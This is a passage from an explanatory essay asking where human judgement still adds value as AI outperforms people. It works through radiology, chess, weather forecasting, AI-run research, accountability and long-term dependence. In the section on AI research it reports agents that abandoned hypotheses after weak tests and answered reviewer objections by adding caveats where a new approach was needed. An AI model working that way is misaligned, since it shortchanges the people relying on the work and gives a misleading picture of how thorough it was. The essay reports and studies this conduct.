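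The other argument is that a weaker judge who can overrule a stronger one adds errors. In the earlier example of 100 films, the radiologist read 80 correctly on her own and the software read 85 correctly. Suppose a new version of the software reads 95 correctly. She and the new version are both right on 78 films, only she is right on 2, only the software is right on 17, and both are wrong on 3.

| | Old software | New software |
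|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 80 |
| Software alone | 85 | 95 |
| Disagreements with one side right | 25 | 19 |
| Right picks needed to beat the software | More than 15 (60%) | More than 17 (89%) |
| Best possible total | 95 | 97 |

She can now gain at most two films, by catching both of the software's errors. Even then, she comes out ahead only if she wrongly rejects no more than one of its 17 right answers. The bird-watchers in Vaccaro and colleagues' example apparently picked the right side in about 86% of disagreements. Even at that impressive rate, she would score about 94.3, slightly less than the software alone.

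Radiologists have struggled to benefit from AI even when its lead over them was smaller. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment in which Alex Moehring and others studied hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but those who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. Radiologists who saw the predictions moved towards the AI's assessment, but not far enough, and they didn't allow for how often they and the AI were judging from the same information. Moehring suggests letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident, so that people can concentrate on the harder ones.

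Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, adds that it costs more to motivate people to check an AI system as the system improves. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a hospital can't see whether a radiologist checks the software's reports properly, so it pays her *w* for each report that turns out to be right. Checking costs her effort worth *c*, the software is wrong with probability *e*, and checking catches a share *d* of its errors. Checking raises her chance of being paid by *e* × *d*, so it is worth her while only if

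*w* > *c* / (*e* × *d*)

If *c* is $2 and *d* is one half, *w* must be at least $27 a report when the software is wrong 15% of the time, $80 at 5%, and $2,000 at 0.2%. The hospital would owe that money on nearly every report, because most are right whether she checks or not. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* therefore says that a rational manager may rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. A hospital could partly avoid this problem by planting known errors, since it would find out who was checking.

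All of this counts every error equally. If the radiologist's two extra right answers are tumours and her 17 errors are false alarms, her readings are still worth keeping when a missed tumour is more than eight and a half times as bad as a needless scan. With the old software, the threshold was one and a half times. A missed tumour may well be that much worse, but the hospital could perhaps get the same protection without her by setting the software to flag more films.

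### Chess after the engines won

Chess players have worked for decades with machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person using an engine (a chess-playing program) could still play better than the engine alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the programs.

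Little of that advantage seems to remain. Correspondence chess is the best place to look for it, since players may use engines and think about a move for days or weeks. Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by an experienced player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. The essayist won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996. In the 32nd world championship final, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*. One participant remembered another tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

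The draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing, because both sides have engines and near-perfect chess probably ends in a draw whoever plays it. Engines playing each other draw so often that one championship starts their games from risky, unbalanced positions, as The Spectator Australia explains. Any contribution people still make hardly ever changes the result, and to measure it, organisers would have to enter an engine without a human partner in the same tournament.

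Chess players haven't lost their own skill, though. The Spectator Australia says that modern players make far fewer mistakes than players of earlier eras. People have kept learning and practising chess because they enjoy playing and watching it, even though any good engine would beat them. Hospitals can't rely on enjoyment to keep staff in practice at reading chest X-rays.

### Weather forecasters and their models

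Weather forecasters continued to improve on computer forecasts for much longer. The Weather Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, compares its forecasters' predictions with those of the computer models they consult. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) examined about two decades of these records. When forecasting whether at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than the main American models and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one.

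But the forecasters did not beat the best automated guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. A statistical program could therefore have provided some of what the forecasters added.

Weather forecasters have two advantages over chess players. First, a chess engine has the whole board, but a forecaster can look at radar and satellite pictures that arrived after the model started its run, and she can compare several models. Second, she finds out the next day whether she was right to change the forecast. A radiologist who has information about the patient that the software lacks shares the first advantage, until the hospital gives the software that information too, but she usually waits much longer to find out whether she was right.

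In 1977 Leonard Snellman of the National Weather Service warned of a "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters would stop practising meteorology and simply pass on what the computer produced. Novak and colleagues' figures suggest that this hadn't happened at one national centre more than thirty years later. They offer little evidence about local offices, and don't measure how well anyone would forecast without the models.

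Many forecasters now also have AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025. These models are often more accurate than physics-based ones, but *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading physics-based model was still better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. A forecaster can help by recognising when a record is likely and which model to believe.

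The forecaster also has to turn a forecast into a warning. In October 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model helped forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen exceptionally fast before it reached Jamaica. The forecasters had to decide whether to base a public warning on that prediction. Their judgement is harder to score than a rainfall forecast, and nobody has a twenty-year record of it.

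### Outages and unfamiliar conditions

When the software is down, a radiologist can be less accurate than it and still be useful, as long as her readings are better than none. Someone who reads 80 films in 100 correctly easily meets that standard. A hospital therefore needs radiologists of ordinary competence, and only enough of them for the work that can't wait. If it reads 1,000 films a day, 100 of them urgent, and each radiologist can read 50 a day, two radiologists can cover the urgent films during an outage, while reading every film would take 20. A screening clinic that can postpone its readings may not need any backup radiologists.

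A second program from another supplier would further reduce the need for human judgement as a backup, unless the same power cut or network failure stopped both programs. The US Naval Academy decided in 2015 to teach navigation by the stars again, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. The Navy needs its navigators to have that skill, but motorists don't need it.

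People need far more skill when conditions are unlike the training data, because the software keeps producing answers and someone has to notice that they are wrong. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from an AI model's training data and tested the model on category 5 storms. It could not forecast them accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learnt from strong storms elsewhere.

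A new disease or a new type of scanner could similarly make a hospital's software unreliable. Experienced people could be misled too, because their intuition also comes from past cases. They would have to reason from what they know about lungs and X-rays, which takes deep expertise. A small group of specialists could do this for a whole country, but they would depend on local staff who know enough to report when the software's answers stop making sense.

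### Errors that every user shares

Suppose software misses 5% of a certain kind of tumour and a radiologist misses 20%. A second opinion from the same software would miss the same tumours, so the chance of a miss would still be 5%. If the second opinion came from the radiologist instead, and her errors were independent of the software's, both would miss the tumour only 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). The radiologist is therefore a better second reader than another copy of the software, even though she misses more tumours, provided that the hospital follows up whatever either of them finds.

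This arrangement also produces more false alarms, and in practice the two readers' errors overlap, since a tumour that is hard for software to spot may be hard for a person too. The second reader also doesn't have to be human. Moehring thinks a slightly weaker AI system can be a better partner for a doctor if it has learnt from information the doctor doesn't have. Two programs trained on different data might complement each other in the same way.

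People are more clearly useful for finding out that a shared error exists. If the software misreads one film in 1,000 in the same way, a health service needs about 3,000 randomly chosen films to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If its independent readers recognise the error only half the time, it needs about 6,000 to have the same chance of catching one. Reading those at 50 films a day takes 120 days, and the number needed is the same however many hospitals use the software.

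The readers must work without the software and be as good as today's specialists, but one or two would be enough for an entire country. They would then need to find more examples, because a single mistake doesn't reveal a pattern. A few readers might also share habits and overlook the same thing, which is a reason to train them in different places.

### Who decides what is worth doing?

Rousse and Scapini distinguish discernment, "the capacity to tell what is worth doing", from the rest of judgement. AI research is a good place to look for discernment because AI now does so much of the other work.

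In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

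The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Each agent could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. The reviewer raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed a new approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

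Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. The researchers acknowledge that some of them were known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

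Agents do much better when they have a score to aim for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

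Anthropic regards research taste and judgement as a human advantage "for now". It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared these suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly.

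In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced the rating itself, using Claude models to investigate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and rate how much of the work AI had done, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Even if the figure is accurate, it is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results, because it measures how much of the work Claude did, and a person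 may still have chosen the question.

If research continues this way, it will need fewer people to choose directions, and those people will need to be very skilled. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. It also says its employees typically start with tasks someone else has specified and decide which problems to work on only once they are senior. If Claude does the early tasks, the company will need another way to develop people who can choose well.

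AI may become better than people at choosing promising experiments, since the results show which choices were good. Deciding what the research is for is different, because no result can show that lengthening lives matters more than making treatment cheaper. A patient deciding whether a painful treatment is worth three more months of life has to understand her options, but she doesn't have to know more medicine than the software. Almost everyone needs enough judgement to make that kind of decision.

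### Answering to the people affected

Rousse and Scapini argue that people should not hand answerability over to machines. Their argument requires more people than most of the others, because somebody has to answer for every decision that could seriously harm someone. People can do this without outperforming the software. A doctor, for example, can answer for a diagnosis by explaining why the hospital relies on the software for such cases and knowing when a patient's objection deserves a second look.

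Those second looks need expertise, but there may not be many of them. If the hospital reads 1,000 films a day and one patient in 100 challenges the result, a specialist has ten cases a day to re-examine. She still reads films less accurately than the software, so she should be slow to overrule it based on the film alone. But if a patient tells her about a rib broken ten years ago, she has information that the software didn't have.

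The specialist must also have the time and authority to change the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame when a system fails but had little control over it. A radiologist who has to sign 400 of the software's reports a day is in that position, and her signature doesn't make the diagnoses any safer.

### Could people become too dependent to recover?

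In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell raises a longer-term worry that he calls enfeeblement. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning what each generation needs to keep civilisation going. Until now they had no choice, because knowledge was useless unless someone learnt it. If machines can run things without us, we may lose that reason to learn, and after a few generations we may be unable to take back control or even understand what the machines are doing.

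A society could protect individual professions fairly cheaply. In the earlier example of a profession that takes in 100 people a year and has 2,000 experienced members, taking in ten a year would support 200 experienced members. Those 200 would need real cases to work on, and they would need public money because no single hospital would gain enough from employing them.

Such a reserve would address only part of Russell's worry, which is about people in general. If most adults could no longer follow an argument about how their society should use its machines, keeping 200 radiologists in reserve wouldn't help much. To prevent that, nearly everyone would need a broad education and some practice at making decisions that matter, though few would need expert skill in any one field. Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural, with people coming to value ability and independence for their own sake.

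The history of calculators offers only limited reassurance, because people who stopped doing long division still had most of their thinking left to do. A machine that could do nearly all of it would leave them much less to move on to. People don't always stop learning a skill when a machine does it better, as chess players showed by continuing to learn after engines surpassed them. But chess is a game people choose to play, and it's much less clear that enough people would choose to study a subject like tax law if a machine could do the work better.
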